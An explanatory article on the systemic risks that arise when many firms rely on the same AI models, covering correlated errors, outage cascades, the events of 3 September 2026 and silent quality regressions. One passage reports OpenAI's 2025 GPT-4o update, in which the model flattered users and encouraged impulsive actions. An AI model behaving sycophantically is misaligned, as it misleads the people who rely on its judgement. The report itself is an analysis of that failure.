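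The paradox also disappears under some kinds of error. In the Plackett-Luce model, a ranker picks each name from those left, as if starting again. The second name on a shared list is then as good as one from a fresh ranking of the remaining candidates, so sharing does no harm. In one simulation with fifteen candidates and Laplace-distributed errors, which produce more extreme mistakes than the usual bell curve, a firm did better by copying its rival's ranking than by using an equally accurate one of its own. Nobody has established which kind of error real hiring algorithms make.

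The losses in Kleinberg and Raghavan's examples are mostly small. With three firms and four candidates, average value fell from about 0.552 to 0.551, and in another case the loss was about 4%. The loss can be much larger if a bad hire costs a firm more than the hire produces, and sharing can then turn a total gain into a total loss. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos, 2026) shows that firms that choose selfishly still get at least half the value of the best possible arrangement, for any number of firms and ranking methods. This holds if no hire has negative value and every ranking method is more likely to order two candidates correctly than incorrectly. A shared model with a systematic blind spot could violate the second assumption, and without that assumption the loss has no limit.

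### Costs that fall on others

In the hiring model, the two firms bear the whole loss, but when a shared system fails at many firms at once, outsiders bear part of the loss. The haulage company waiting for forty late payments, for example, had no say in which invoice system its customers bought. Economists call such a cost an externality, and a firm has little reason to consider it when choosing a system.

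Banks face the same conflict when they spread their investments. Suppose two banks can each invest in two kinds of loan, and in any year each kind has a 9% chance of a slump and a 1% chance of a collapse, independently of the other. A bank that holds only one kind fails if that kind slumps or collapses, which happens in 10% of years. A bank that holds half of each survives a slump in one kind, but fails if either kind collapses or both slump, which happens in 2.8% of years. Both banks therefore prefer the mixture, but they then hold the same loans and fail in the same years.

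| | Each bank fails | Both fail together |
|---|---|---|
| One bank holds each kind of loan | 10% | 1% |
| Both banks hold the mixture | 2.8% | 2.8% |

Each bank is safer, but the banking system is more likely to lose both. Which arrangement is better depends on how much worse it is to lose two banks than one. With these numbers, the mixture is better for society unless a joint failure costs more than ten times as much as a single one. The cost tends to grow faster than the number of failures because an economy absorbs scattered losses more easily. A regulator therefore has to choose between letting every bank make itself as safe as possible and forcing some of them to use a different AI system.

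A firm may even prefer to fail at the same time as its rivals. If only its payment system fails, customers go to rivals and the board asks who chose the system. If every rival's system fails too, customers have nowhere to go, and the manager can say that everybody bought the same product. Governments are also more likely to rescue a whole industry than a single firm. A joint failure can therefore be less harmful to a firm than failing alone, even though it does more damage to everyone else.

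### Accuracy, price and habit

Firms tend to choose the same AI system for ordinary commercial reasons. The most obvious is accuracy, because firms read the same benchmark results and try the same few leading models. Price also favors large providers, because training a model costs roughly the same however many customers it has. A provider that spends $1 billion on training has to recover $1,000 from each firm if it has a million customers, or $1 million from each if it has a thousand. The provider with the most customers can therefore charge less or spend more on the next model.

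Popular models are easier to connect to a firm's other software. Makers of accounting and customer software tend to build connections to the most widely used models first, so a firm that picks another model may have to build and maintain its own connections. A firm that has already written instructions for one model and tested them on its own records would have to repeat much of that work to switch.

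Customers and auditors also have good reasons to prefer widely used systems, which makes those systems slightly more popular. A large customer that has already checked one provider's security will readily accept a supplier that uses that provider, but would have to do another review for an unfamiliar one. An auditor who already knows how a system fails needs less time to examine it.

The resulting concentration is visible in hiring, for example. Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, note that many employers screen applicants with algorithms from the same few vendors. Their data cover about 4 million applications. According to the blogger elmerdata's summary in *Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026), the data come from a single vendor serving 156 employers, and 42 of that vendor's models screened applicants at more than one company.

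Firms may also find it hard to leave a shared AI system. *Artificial Intelligence and Systemic Risk* (2026) presents a theoretical model of financial markets in which human skill declines as firms rely on AI. Firms converge on similar strategies because doing so is profitable, and by the time it no longer is, the human judgement they would return to has become worse. They therefore need a stronger reason to leave the shared system than they needed to join it. The same mechanism is plausible in other work. For example, a firm that dismissed its invoice clerks five years ago cannot draw on their experience when it begins to doubt its AI system.

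### What sharing gives in return

Sharing a system also has benefits, and some common complaints about it are wrong. *Monoculture in Matching Markets* (Peng and Garg, 2023) extends the hiring model to a market with many firms and many applicants, where applicants also have preferences among firms. Under monoculture, all firms use one shared estimate of each applicant's value; otherwise, each firm makes an independent estimate.

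On average, applicants are better off under the shared estimate. Anyone who scores well at one firm scores well at all of them, gets many offers and takes the best. In the model, every applicant who finds a job gets their first choice. The number of people without a job stays the same because the number of openings is fixed. Sharing also reduces the advantage of people who can send many applications, since additional applications mostly get the same score. Kim and colleagues' simulation also found that hired applicants did best under a single model.

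Firms do worse when they share an estimate, and by more than in the two-firm model. With independent estimates, an applicant needs only one firm to rate them highly. When there are many firms, strong applicants almost always get a high enough rating somewhere and weak ones almost never do, provided that extreme errors are rare enough. Together, the firms then hire nearly the best applicants, even though each firm judges poorly. A shared estimate removes this effect. Some strong applicants then lose jobs to weaker ones, so they may prefer independent judgement even though the average applicant does not.

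Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, go further in defending a shared algorithm. They reject the claim that an applicant turned down by one firm will be turned down by all, because the runner-up at the first firm may be the top remaining candidate at the second. They also argue that discrimination may be easier to find and remove when one algorithm determines every outcome than when outcomes depend on dozens of algorithms and the order in which firms hire. They accept that using a variety of algorithms gathers more information, but suggest that a vendor could combine them into one and sell it to every firm, though they are unsure whether this is practical. It would also leave every firm exposed to an outage at that vendor.

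Hedden and Raghavan's argument about applicants, like Peng and Garg's, relies on a fixed number of jobs. When one person misses out, another gets the place, so a shared mistake mostly shifts harm between applicants rather than adding to it. Hedden and Raghavan acknowledge that the answer changes if firms hire everyone above a set score. Lending often works that way, and so does invoice approval. If a thousand firms wrongly reject the same kind of invoice, no other supplier receives the money instead, so the losses add up and the reassuring results about hiring do not apply.

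Competition gives firms a reason to differ. Raghavan (2024), in *Competition and Diversity in Generative AI*, models producers who use AI to make content and must share the demand if they make the same thing. Suppose two producers can each serve a market worth 3 or one worth 2. If both choose the larger, they get 1.5 each, and either would gain by moving to the smaller one. In equilibrium, each chooses the larger market with 80% probability. On average, the two then serve demand worth 3.6, compared with 3 if both always chose the larger. If each chose the larger market only 60% of the time, they would serve 3.8, the most possible when both use the same strategy. Raghavan proves that throughout his model, more competition produces more variety, but still less than would be best for society.

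He also had language models play Scattergories, a word game that rewards valid answers nobody else gives. Which model did best depended on how much competition there was, and a weaker model could still attract users because its answers were different. But *When Shippers Become Algorithms* (2026) cites coordination experiments by Ballestero and colleagues in which language models kept giving similar answers even when different ones earned more, while people in the same position diverged. A firm that wants to be different from its competitors may therefore have to choose a different model.

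Firms are under strong pressure to differ from competitors in advertising or product design, where a copy is worth less than an original. But competition gives them little reason to avoid sharing the back-office systems that keep them running, because no customer pays more when a firm checks its invoices in an unusual way.

A large provider can also protect its system better than most users could protect their own. If a thousand firms each spend $20,000 a year on security, each can afford a few weeks of a specialist's time. One provider with the same $20 million can pay for a team that watches the system day and night. A provider can also repair security holes faster. If it closes a hole for all thousand firms within a day, they are exposed for at most 1,000 firm-days in total, compared with 30,000 if each firm repairs its own copy after an average of thirty days. But a single break-in at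 the provider could expose all thousand firms, so attackers will try far harder to break into the provider than into any one firm.

### When the cost of failing together outweighs better accuracy

The bank example leads to a general rule for two firms. With separate systems, let each fail with probability p and both fail together with probability j. With a better system that they share, both fail together with probability q. Let c be the total cost of a joint failure, counted in lone failures. If q is greater than j, sharing is worse for society when

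c > 2 (p − j) / (q − j)

If two failures cost twice as much as one, c is 2 and the shared system is better whenever it fails less often than the separate ones. A shared system that fails less often can therefore be worse only if costs grow faster than the number of failures. If q is no greater than j, sharing is better no matter how large c is.

Different providers' models make correlated errors, so separate systems are less valuable than they would be if they failed independently. The table shows the value of c above which separate systems are worth keeping if each fails 2% of the time. The second column assumes independent failures, and the third assumes a correlation of 0.45, roughly what researchers have measured for the errors of frontier models on some tests.

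| Failure rate of the shared system | Separate systems independent | Separate systems correlated at 0.45 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5% | 2.7 | 3.7 |
| 1.0% | 4.1 | 28 |
| 0.9% | 4.6 | Never worthwhile |

Belgaid (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture in Machine Learning-based Site-Specific Fertilizer Recommendation*, derived a similar rule for many users, in this case farms that follow an AI model's advice on fertiliser. Let r₁ be the average squared error of the best model, r₂ that of the second best, and ρ the correlation between the errors of two farms on the same model. λ is the extra cost to society when all farms make the same error, as a multiple of the direct cost to the farms. If there are many farms and the two models' errors are independent, moving some farms to the second model helps when

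λ > (r₂ − r₁) / (2 ρ r₁)

If the second model's squared error is 10% higher and ρ is 0.25, the threshold is 0.2, meaning a shared error need only cost society an extra fifth of what it costs the farms. But if the errors shared by each model's users have a correlation of 0.95 across the two models, the threshold rises to about 55. Belgaid applied the approach to five Moroccan cereal systems, with λ set at 20. A mix of three models reduced the total modelled loss by 11% to 42% when their shared errors were independent, by 1% to 16% when the correlation was 0.5, and by almost nothing at 0.95. He measured the models' accuracy but assumed ρ, λ and the correlations, so these percentages illustrate the rule and do not estimate what farms would gain.

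A firm choosing for itself counts its own loss and ignores the suppliers, customers and lenders who suffer more when everyone fails together. In the two-firm rule, this amounts to setting c at 2, or lower if the firm minds failing less when others fail too. At that value, the firm buys the shared system whenever it is even slightly more reliable. Even if the true value is 5 or 30, the firm will make the same choice unless something, such as regulation or the price of insurance, makes it bear the difference.

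## When a shared AI service stops working

Suppose the AI service that approves invoices for a thousand firms stops at nine in the morning and comes back at noon. When the first requests fail or get no answer, each firm's software usually tries again a few seconds later, so the service soon receives more requests than on a normal day. Some work also stops halfway. If an AI agent sends a payment but loses its connection before recording it, the firm may pay the same invoice twice when the agent restarts.

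A firm can put off sending invoices until noon, but some other work has to be done immediately. A customer who gets no answer from a sales chatbot may buy elsewhere, and a shop may lose a sale if the fraud check on a card payment returns no result.

For work that can wait, the delay depends on how much spare capacity the service has after the repair. If new work normally takes up a share u of the service's capacity, the queue from an outage of T hours takes

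u T / (1 − u)

hours to clear. At 70% load, a three-hour outage takes another seven hours to clear, and at 90% it takes 27. If only one firm had lost its connection, the provider could have cleared that firm's backlog in minutes. When all thousand firms come back at noon, they compete for the same spare 30%, and the last late invoice gets its approval at seven in the evening.

Repeated attempts to connect can also start an outage. OpenAI (2026) reported that on 2 June 2026, a new configuration made one of its internal services connect repeatedly to a component that several products shared, which used up capacity in the shared infrastructure. Some ChatGPT users could not log in, and Codex, the company's programming tool, rejected users' requests as if they had sent too many. Responses also slowed on the API, the interface through which other firms' software calls OpenAI's models.

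A second failure can occur during recovery. On 23 July, one of OpenAI's infrastructure providers mistakenly removed network routes during maintenance, which cut traffic to and from a region. Services began to recover after about three and a half hours. According to OpenAI (2026), the provider's automatic defences against floods of malicious requests then started dropping traffic in other regions, and full recovery took another three hours. OpenAI does not explain what triggered the defences, though a sudden return of traffic can look like an attack.

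### When customers move to a substitute

A firm with a second provider can switch its work there, which engineers call failover. This works well when one firm does it, but can overload the remaining providers when many firms do it at once. If three equal providers each run at 70% of capacity, and one fails and its customers divide evenly between the other two, the load on each of those two rises to 105% of capacity.

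If one of n equal providers fails, the others can take over its work only if each provider normally runs at no more than (n − 1) / n of its capacity.

| Equal providers | Highest load at which the rest can take over | Load on each survivor if all ran at 70% |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 140% |
| 3 | 67% | 105% |
| 4 | 75% | 93% |
| 5 | 80% | 88% |

When customers of a failed AI service switch to the remaining providers, a load just 5% above capacity can leave far more than 5% of requests without a useful answer. The queue grows by 5% of a minute's work every minute, so after ten minutes a new request waits half a minute. If customers' software gives up after thirty seconds, the providers end up working on requests that nobody is waiting for, while retries add to the load. Almost no one then gets a useful answer, including the providers' existing customers. Providers can prevent this by limiting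 how much each customer may send and refusing the rest immediately, which protects existing customers but leaves those of the failed service without a substitute.

In the three-provider example, the two remaining providers can absorb up to about 86% of the failed provider's work. Today much of that work would probably not move to them, because switching models is difficult. Overload could therefore become more likely as more firms set up automatic failover, even though each is right to do so.

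The clearest documented cases are failures within a single provider. According to OpenAI (2026), a routing change on 14 July 2026 sent far more of ChatGPT's web traffic than intended to a small part of its capacity. That part became overloaded, and requests failed for about 40 minutes until engineers reversed the change. Five days later, a database copy in one region became unavailable during cloud maintenance. Engineers moved traffic away from the region, which worked because the receiving systems had room for it, and OpenAI (2026) reports that service was back to normal within an hour of the first errors.

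There is less evidence that an outage at one provider overloads its competitors. When ChatGPT went down in June 2024, the AI search service Perplexity told visitors that it was over capacity, and Tech Newsday's *AI meltdown* (2024) attributed this to a surge in requests. The surge may well have come from displaced ChatGPT users, but nobody published figures on where the requests came from. Claude, Anthropic's AI system, also failed that morning but showed a different kind of error message.

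### The outages of 3 September 2026

On the morning of 3 September 2026, ChatGPT, Claude and Grok all had outages. Outages at one of these services are common, but Walker (2026), in *Widespread AI outage underway*, called it unusual for all three to go down at once.

The times below are in Pacific time. Most come from copies of the companies' status logs in Pulsetic's *Elevated errors for multiple models* (2026), Pulsetic's *Elevated errors across ChatGPT and Codex* (2026) and Pingoru's *Elevated errors for Anthropic Models* (2026). The times of the routing error come from Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026), and the time of Grok's recovery comes from ITPro's *Outages at OpenAI, Anthropic, and xAI should be a wake-up call*.

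| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 6:26 | Anthropic reports errors in several Claude models |
| About 6:30 | Grok's outage begins |
| 7:17 | Cursor, a programming tool that uses other companies' models, reports failures in Claude models |
| 7:43 | OpenAI's routing error begins |
| 7:58 | OpenAI posts its first notice |
| 8:17 | OpenAI puts a fix for the routing error in place |
| 8:25 | Only two Claude models, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5, still have errors |
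| 9:16 | Claude's errors end |
| 9:31 | Cursor closes its incident |
| 9:55 | OpenAI closes its incident, after a second period of errors |
| 10:05 | Grok is working again |

SpaceXAI confirmed that an outage at its "Memphis compute center" came before Grok's problems and apologised to "impacted compute partners" without naming them. Elon Musk promised corrective action, but the company did not say what had failed, according to Engadget's *SpaceXAI apologizes for outage that affected Grok and other 'compute partners'* (2026).

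Anthropic is one of those partners in that it rents computing power in Memphis from SpaceX. ITPro reported in May that the contract covers all the capacity of the Colossus 1 data centre. *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) gives the price as $1.25 billion a month, citing Bloomberg. CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages* notes that Anthropic blamed its own outage on an "infrastructure issue" but named no outside provider.

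The timing makes a link between Claude's and Grok's outages likely. Suppose each service had an outage every ten days, starting at random times. Outages of the two services would then start within five minutes of each other about once in forty years. Real outages cluster in working hours, when engineers make changes, so coincidences would be more common, but still rare. The pattern of errors is consistent with a link too. Anthropic also uses infrastructure from Amazon, Google and Microsoft, so losing one site could disrupt some of its models and spare others. But many software faults would look the same from outside.

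If Anthropic rents all of Colossus 1, Grok presumably runs in other buildings. To disrupt both services, a single fault would have had to hit something the buildings share, such as a power supply or a network connection. This is plausible for neighbouring data centres, but neither company has confirmed it.

OpenAI's outage is harder to connect with the other two. ITPro found no reported downtime that day at Amazon's, Microsoft's or Google's cloud services, and the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare told ITPro that its own network was working normally. A fault at one of the large cloud companies is therefore unlikely to have caused all three outages. Some users on X suggested instead that people who could not use Claude or Grok moved to ChatGPT and overloaded it.

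The order of events fits this theory, since ChatGPT failed more than an hour after the other two. But OpenAI attributed the failure to a routing error, which it fixed at 8:17, while Grok and several Claude models were still failing. If new arrivals alone had caused the failure, fixing the routing should have helped little. The July incident also showed that a routing fault can overload part of ChatGPT without any new users.

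Displaced users could still have made the outage worse, because a misrouted system fails sooner when it is busy. The routing error also may not explain the second period of errors. The overload theory will remain a conjecture unless OpenAI publishes its traffic for that morning and for a normal Thursday.

A day after the outages, none of the three companies had published a detailed explanation, according to International Business Times' *ChatGPT's Outage Drew Over 340,000 Reports*. OpenAI has since marked its incident "Write-up published" on its status page.

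A firm that used Claude and kept Grok in reserve had no useful backup for almost three hours. OpenAI would have been a better backup. Anthropic and SpaceXAI both reported API errors, but OpenAI's notices covered ChatGPT and Codex and did not mention its API, so firms whose software called OpenAI's models directly may have kept working. Three headlines about failed chatbots are therefore weak evidence of how much automated work stopped, and no one has published a reliable estimate.

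Cursor is the clearest example of a firm whose service failed because its suppliers' services did. It posted its first notice about Claude 51 minutes after Anthropic did, and closed the incident 15 minutes after Claude recovered. Cursor's customers could lose access to Claude even if they had no contract with Anthropic.

### Whether outages are becoming more common

Ookla, which owns the outage-tracking site Downdetector, examined American users' problem reports from 1 January 2025 to 16 April 2026. It counted a day as a major disruption when a service received more than ten times its median daily reports for the whole period. Across ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Microsoft Copilot, such days rose from six in the first quarter of 2025 to 16 in the last quarter and 51 in the first quarter of 2026, according to Advanced Television's *AI risk surface has shifted* (2026).

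Claude accounted for 39 of the 51 major disruption days, but the definition exaggerates how much its disruptions increased. Claude drew almost no reports for about the first 195 of the 471 days in the data, until mid-July 2025. Those days lower the median so much that about 85% of the days since mid-July had more reports than the median day. As Claude gained users, a fairly ordinary fault could push reports past ten times the median even if each user had no more trouble than before. Without Claude, the number of major disruption days rose from at most six to twelve.

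ChatGPT, by contrast, had only two major disruption days in early 2026 because its usual number of reports was high, yet it accounted for four of the five largest days in the data. It drew about 68,000 reports on 2 December 2025 alone. Its median number of reports was lower in April 2026 than a year earlier, which suggests it had become more reliable despite heavier use.

User reports also depend on where people complain. On 3 September, Downdetector received more than 340,000 reports about ChatGPT worldwide, its highest total for the service in over a year, according to International Business Times. On Pulsetic, another monitoring site, reports about OpenAI peaked at 11 an hour, compared with 185 for Claude. Downdetector also recorded a rise in complaints about Gemini, although Google never confirmed a full outage. Some of those users may have had a real problem, and others may have blamed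 the wrong service.

Downdetector relies on reports from people, so for firms that run on AI, its biggest gap is outages that interrupt automated work while nobody is watching. If an agent stops approving invoices at three in the morning, nobody may notice until the office opens. Outage counts broken down by length and number of failed API requests would be much more useful, but only the providers have that data.

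The Ookla figures are still reasonable evidence that AI services fail often enough for firms to plan for it. They also capture faults at the cloud companies that AI services run on. Faults at Amazon's cloud service on 20 October 2025 and at Microsoft's on 29 October both showed up in reports about AI services. Luke Kehoe, Ookla's lead analyst, said in Broadband Breakfast's *Ookla* (2026) that firms take on the AI provider's own risk in addition to the cloud company's.

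### When a provider withdraws a model on purpose

A provider may also switch off a working model, for example because of a safety concern or a legal order. The length of the interruption then depends on a decision rather than a repair. In 2026, customers lost access to Claude Fable 5, one of Anthropic's leading models, for about 18 days, roughly 150 times as long as Claude's outage on 3 September.

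Few firms could wait that long. At 70% load, the queue formula gives another 42 days to clear the backlog. Most firms would have to move to a different model, and the easiest choice is usually another from the same provider, since the contract and the software connection stay the same. But instructions that worked on the old model may produce mistakes on the new one, and a firm that switches in a hurry has little time to find them. All the model's users would also have to switch in the same few days.

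In September 2026, OpenAI announced a different kind of interruption, a pause in training, evaluation and inference with tool use for its most capable models. Inference means running a model to produce answers, and tool use lets a model act on them, for example by releasing a payment instead of only recommending it. If the pause had covered customers, it could have stopped agents at every firm that relied on those models, even though the models could still answer questions. The Associated Press described it as a pause in training, which suggests that customers' agents kept working, but OpenAI's broad wording leaves some doubt.

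### The CrowdStrike update of July 2024

The best-documented case of one faulty update hitting many firms involved ordinary security software. CrowdStrike sells a program that monitors computers for signs of attack. At 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024, it sent Windows machines a small file to help the program detect new threats. The file required the program to check 21 values, but the program supplied only 20. According to CrowdStrike's root-cause analysis of August 2024, trying to read the missing value crashed Windows.

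CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes. By then it had crashed about 8.5 million devices, according to an estimate Microsoft published the next day. That was less than 1% of all Windows machines, but many of them belonged to airlines, banks, hospitals, broadcasters and emergency services. The damage was out of proportion to the share of machines hit because large organisations with essential work were the most likely to buy the software.

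The insurer Parametrix estimated that the Fortune 500, excluding Microsoft, lost $5.4 billion directly. It put losses at about $1.9 billion in health care and $1.15 billion in banking, with airlines losing the most per company. It expected insurance to cover only 10% to 20% of the total. These are modelled figures, published within a week of the event by a company that sells insurance against cloud outages. They also leave out smaller firms and most of the world, so total losses worldwide were probably much higher.

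Recovery took far longer than 78 minutes because most of the damaged machines crashed while starting up, before they could download the repair. Someone usually had to start each machine in a restricted mode and delete the file by hand. Encrypted machines also required a 48-digit recovery key, and some firms kept those keys on servers that had crashed too. CrowdStrike's chief executive reported six days later that 97% of the affected Windows installations were running again.

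Delta Air Lines took longer to recover than its main American competitors. It cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days and estimated its loss at $500 million. The system that assigns crews to flights could not keep up with the backlog of changes even after Delta restored it. CrowdStrike disputes how much of the loss it caused and blames Delta's technology for the slow recovery.

An outage at an AI provider should usually be quicker to repair than the CrowdStrike failure. The model runs on the provider's machines, so one correction restores service for every customer, as when OpenAI reversed its routing change on 14 July. Agent software installed on firms' own computers is closer to the CrowdStrike case. If a bad update stops that software from starting, a thousand firms may each need someone to repair it by hand in the same week.

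All four OpenAI incidents from June and July described above began during a planned change, either a new configuration or maintenance by an outside company. In a fifth case, OpenAI traced two waves of errors to a configuration update that was incompatible with the running version of an internal service. These cases suggest that routine work on the systems around a reliable model can make it unavailable, although five published write-ups are not a representative sample.

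### When nobody can do the work by hand

When a computer system failed, firms could once fall back on their staff to do the work. Suppose a firm employed twenty clerks who each handled 100 invoices a day, and kept only four after AI took over. A three-hour outage would hardly matter. But if the AI service were withdrawn for 18 days, or about thirteen working days, 26,000 invoices would arrive and the four clerks could process 5,200 of them, or 2,600 if lack of practice had halved their speed.

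Skill can fade within months. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared examinations done without AI at four Polish centres before and after the centres introduced AI to help doctors find growths in the bowel. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, in 28.4% of these examinations before the change and 22.4% afterwards. The study did not assign doctors at random, so differences between the patients in the two periods could explain part of the drop. It also concerns a highly specialised task, and invoice clerks may keep their skills for longer.

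Staff who take over from the AI system need information and permissions as well as skill. The remaining clerks may not know which suppliers have special terms, because the system has handled those cases for years. They may no longer have permission to release money at the bank. When the service returns, someone must find the payments that stopped halfway and prevent the system from sending them again, which is difficult for people who have never followed the process from start to finish.

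One firm could hire sixteen temporary clerks to fill the gap, but a thousand firms would need 16,000 at once, and few people would still be doing that kind of work. The same shortage could affect repairs. The disruption on 3 September hit both Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and Codex, so engineers who relied on either to fix their firm's software could lose it just when they needed it.

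## When a shared AI system keeps working but decides wrongly

A silent error can cost more than an outage, because firms go on acting on the wrong decisions and the damage grows until someone notices. Four numbers determine how many decisions go wrong:

wrong decisions = firms × decisions per firm per day × error rate × days until detection

Suppose 500 firms each put 2,000 invoices a day through the same model, and an update makes it misjudge 0.5% of them. If nobody notices for 20 working days, the firms make 500 × 2,000 × 0.5% × 20 = 100,000 wrong decisions. A three-hour outage at the same firms would delay about 375,000 invoices, but the firms could process nearly all of them by the next day, and most of the delays would cost nothing.

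After a silent error, the firms have to find the 100,000 wrong decisions among the 20 million that the model made. If a clerk can recheck an invoice for 50 cents, rechecking them all costs $10 million, or $100 per mistake. If the provider can tell the firms that the fault affects only one type of invoice, which makes up 2% of the total, rechecking costs $200,000. Reversing the mistakes at perhaps $30 each adds $3 million either way.

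Late detection also makes each mistake harder to repair, because a supplier may have spent a double payment or run out of cash waiting for a missing one. If the system makes r wrong decisions a day and the fault takes T days to detect, the mistakes will have gone uncorrected for a total of about r T² / 2 invoice-days, or a million in the example. Detecting the fault after 10 days instead of 20 would halve the number of mistakes and cut this total to a quarter.

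How soon someone notices a mistake depends partly on who it hurts. If the model rejects a valid invoice, the supplier will call within days or weeks, but a supplier who is paid twice has much less reason to call.

### Updates that change a model's judgement

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update that had made its model GPT-4o sycophantic, or too eager to please. In ChatGPT, the model flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday the company could see a problem, and it changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

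Detection therefore took about three days and full repair about five. OpenAI did not say what share of conversations the fault affected, but the fault presumably reached nearly everyone who used GPT-4o in ChatGPT once the rollout was complete. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main signal that had kept sycophancy in check. The update did well in automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but no test measured sycophancy, and OpenAI released the update. User ratings were a poor way to catch this fault because a sycophantic model pleases the people who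 rate it. Similarly, a firm that relies on complaints to find mistakes would miss double payments, because people who are paid twice are unlikely to complain.

OpenAI had not drawn attention to the update beforehand because it expected a subtle effect. Anyone who used GPT-4o to review business plans or expense claims had no particular reason to recheck its answers that weekend.

Providers can also knowingly release an update that makes some answers worse because it has other benefits. On 29 October 2026, a new version of GPT-6 Luna, the model behind ChatGPT's free plan, began giving shorter and less flattering answers. It made more factual errors than the 7 October version on all six of OpenAI's measures, though fewer than the August model, according to Infobae's *ChatGPT gratis responde más corto y adula menos, pero cometió más errores* (2026). Its score on difficult health questions fell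 from 27.2 to 22.8 out of 100. OpenAI published these results, but users who don't read safety documents would notice only that the answers were shorter.

### Faults in the systems around a model

A model's answers can also get worse without any change to the model. In August and September 2025, three overlapping faults in Anthropic's infrastructure degraded Claude's answers. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) gives the dates and, for one fault, the share of requests affected. In spring 2026, three changes to the Claude Code programming tool had a similar effect, according to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*.

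| Fault | Began | Ended | Share affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some requests went to the wrong servers | 5 August 2025 | 4 to 18 September 2025, depending on the platform | 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 at first, 16% in the worst hour |
| Stray characters appeared in answers | 25 August 2025 | 2 September 2025 | Not stated |
| The likeliest next word sometimes dropped out | 25 or 26 August 2025 | 4 to 12 September 2025, depending on the model | Not stated |
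| Claude Code reasoned less by default | 4 March 2026 | 7 April 2026 | Not stated |
| Claude Code lost its earlier reasoning | 26 March 2026 | 10 April 2026 | Only sessions left idle for over an hour |
| An instruction to be brief made code worse | 16 April 2026 | 20 April 2026 | Not stated |

The first fault sent ordinary requests to servers set up for much longer texts. It stayed small for more than three weeks, until a routine change in how Anthropic spread its traffic made it much worse on 29 August. About 30% of Claude Code users during this period had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server, and their follow-up messages were then likely to go there too. Users' reports contradicted each other because one user could get many poor answers while another got none.

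The 0.8% and 16% figures are the share of requests that were misrouted, and many of those requests may still have produced a usable answer. The error rate for the damage formula would be lower, but Anthropic did not publish one. Firms that bought Claude through other cloud companies were less exposed, with the misrouted share peaking at 0.18% on Amazon's platform and staying below 0.0004% on Google's. Firms using the same model can therefore differ greatly in their exposure to a fault in how a provider runs it.

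Users began to complain in early August, but Anthropic could not at first distinguish their reports from the usual complaints. It began investigating in late August, roughly three weeks after the first fault appeared. On 12 September it announced that it had found the causes, as the incident log *Model output quality* (2025) records. The company's tests had missed the problem partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Privacy rules also limited which conversations engineers could read.

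The fault that dropped the most likely word appeared after an attempted repair. In December 2024, engineers had added a workaround for a related problem. In August 2025 they removed it, thinking they had fixed the cause, and exposed a deeper bug that it had hidden.

In the first of the three changes in 2026, Anthropic deliberately reduced how long Claude Code reasoned by default so that users would wait less. In its own tests, quality fell only slightly, but users found the loss larger, and Anthropic reversed the change after 34 days. The second change introduced a bug. The program was supposed to delete the model's old reasoning once after a session had been idle for an hour, but it kept deleting it at every later step, which made Claude forgetful and repetitive. The bug got through human and automated code reviews, several kinds of tests and use by Anthropic's own staff. Anthropic took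 over a week to find the cause because two unrelated experiments made the bug hard to reproduce.

None of the three changes in 2026 affected firms whose software called Anthropic's models directly. But the changes did affect the Claude Agent SDK, a kit other firms use to build their own agents, so some of the damage could have reached products that do not carry Anthropic's name.

### Unfamiliar cases and corrupted data

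A model can start making mistakes even when no one has changed it or the systems around it. If a new tax rule creates a kind of invoice that did not exist when the developer trained the model, the model may suddenly make many errors on those invoices at every firm that uses it to process them. The Bank of England warns that AI models may have particular difficulty responding to extreme events without historical precedent.

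A sound model can make wrong decisions if its data is wrong. Suppose 500 firms take suppliers' bank details from the same commercial database, and someone changes an account number in it. Every firm's model reads the number correctly and sends the money to the wrong account. Firms that use different models would make the same payment, so comparing the models would not reveal the error. An attacker can also corrupt a model's training data, which the Bank of England lists among the cyber risks of AI.

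These errors are harder to undo than a bad update. OpenAI could restore the earlier version of GPT-4o, but an earlier version of the invoice model would also lack the new tax rule and read the same wrong account number.

### Agreement mistaken for confirmation

People often check a decision by comparing it with what others have decided. An auditor, for example, may compare invoice rejection rates across an industry and investigate any firm that stands out. If 500 firms in the industry use the same model, a fault in it raises all their rejection rates together, and none of them stands out. The auditor is then most likely to investigate a firm that still uses clerks, because it pays invoices that the others reject.

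A second AI system is a weaker check than it seems, for the same reason. Suppose two models each approve or reject every invoice, each is wrong 1% of the time, and a firm acts only when they agree. The share of agreed decisions that are wrong depends on ρ, the correlation between the two models' errors.

| Second opinion from | ρ | Wrong decisions per 100,000 agreed |
|---|---|---|
| An independent model | 0 | 10 |
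| A different frontier model | 0.45 | 460 |
| The same model, asked again | 0.80 | 805 |
| An exact copy that always answers alike | 1 | 1,000 |

A second opinion from a different frontier model removes about half of the mistakes, at a correlation typical of those researchers have measured, whereas an independent one would remove 99%. The second model is still useful, but a firm that assumes independence will believe the decisions on which the models agree are about 45 times safer than they are.

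*Scaling Sameness* (2026), from the Australian research organisation Gradient Institute, describes why nobody notices such failures. All the AI agents reach the same conclusion with high confidence and none raises an alarm, so the system appears to a supervisor to be working as intended. The paper suggests treating unanimity on ambiguous or novel cases as a possible warning sign. This is sensible but hard to apply, because someone first has to recognise that a case is novel, and the models may all have treated it as routine.

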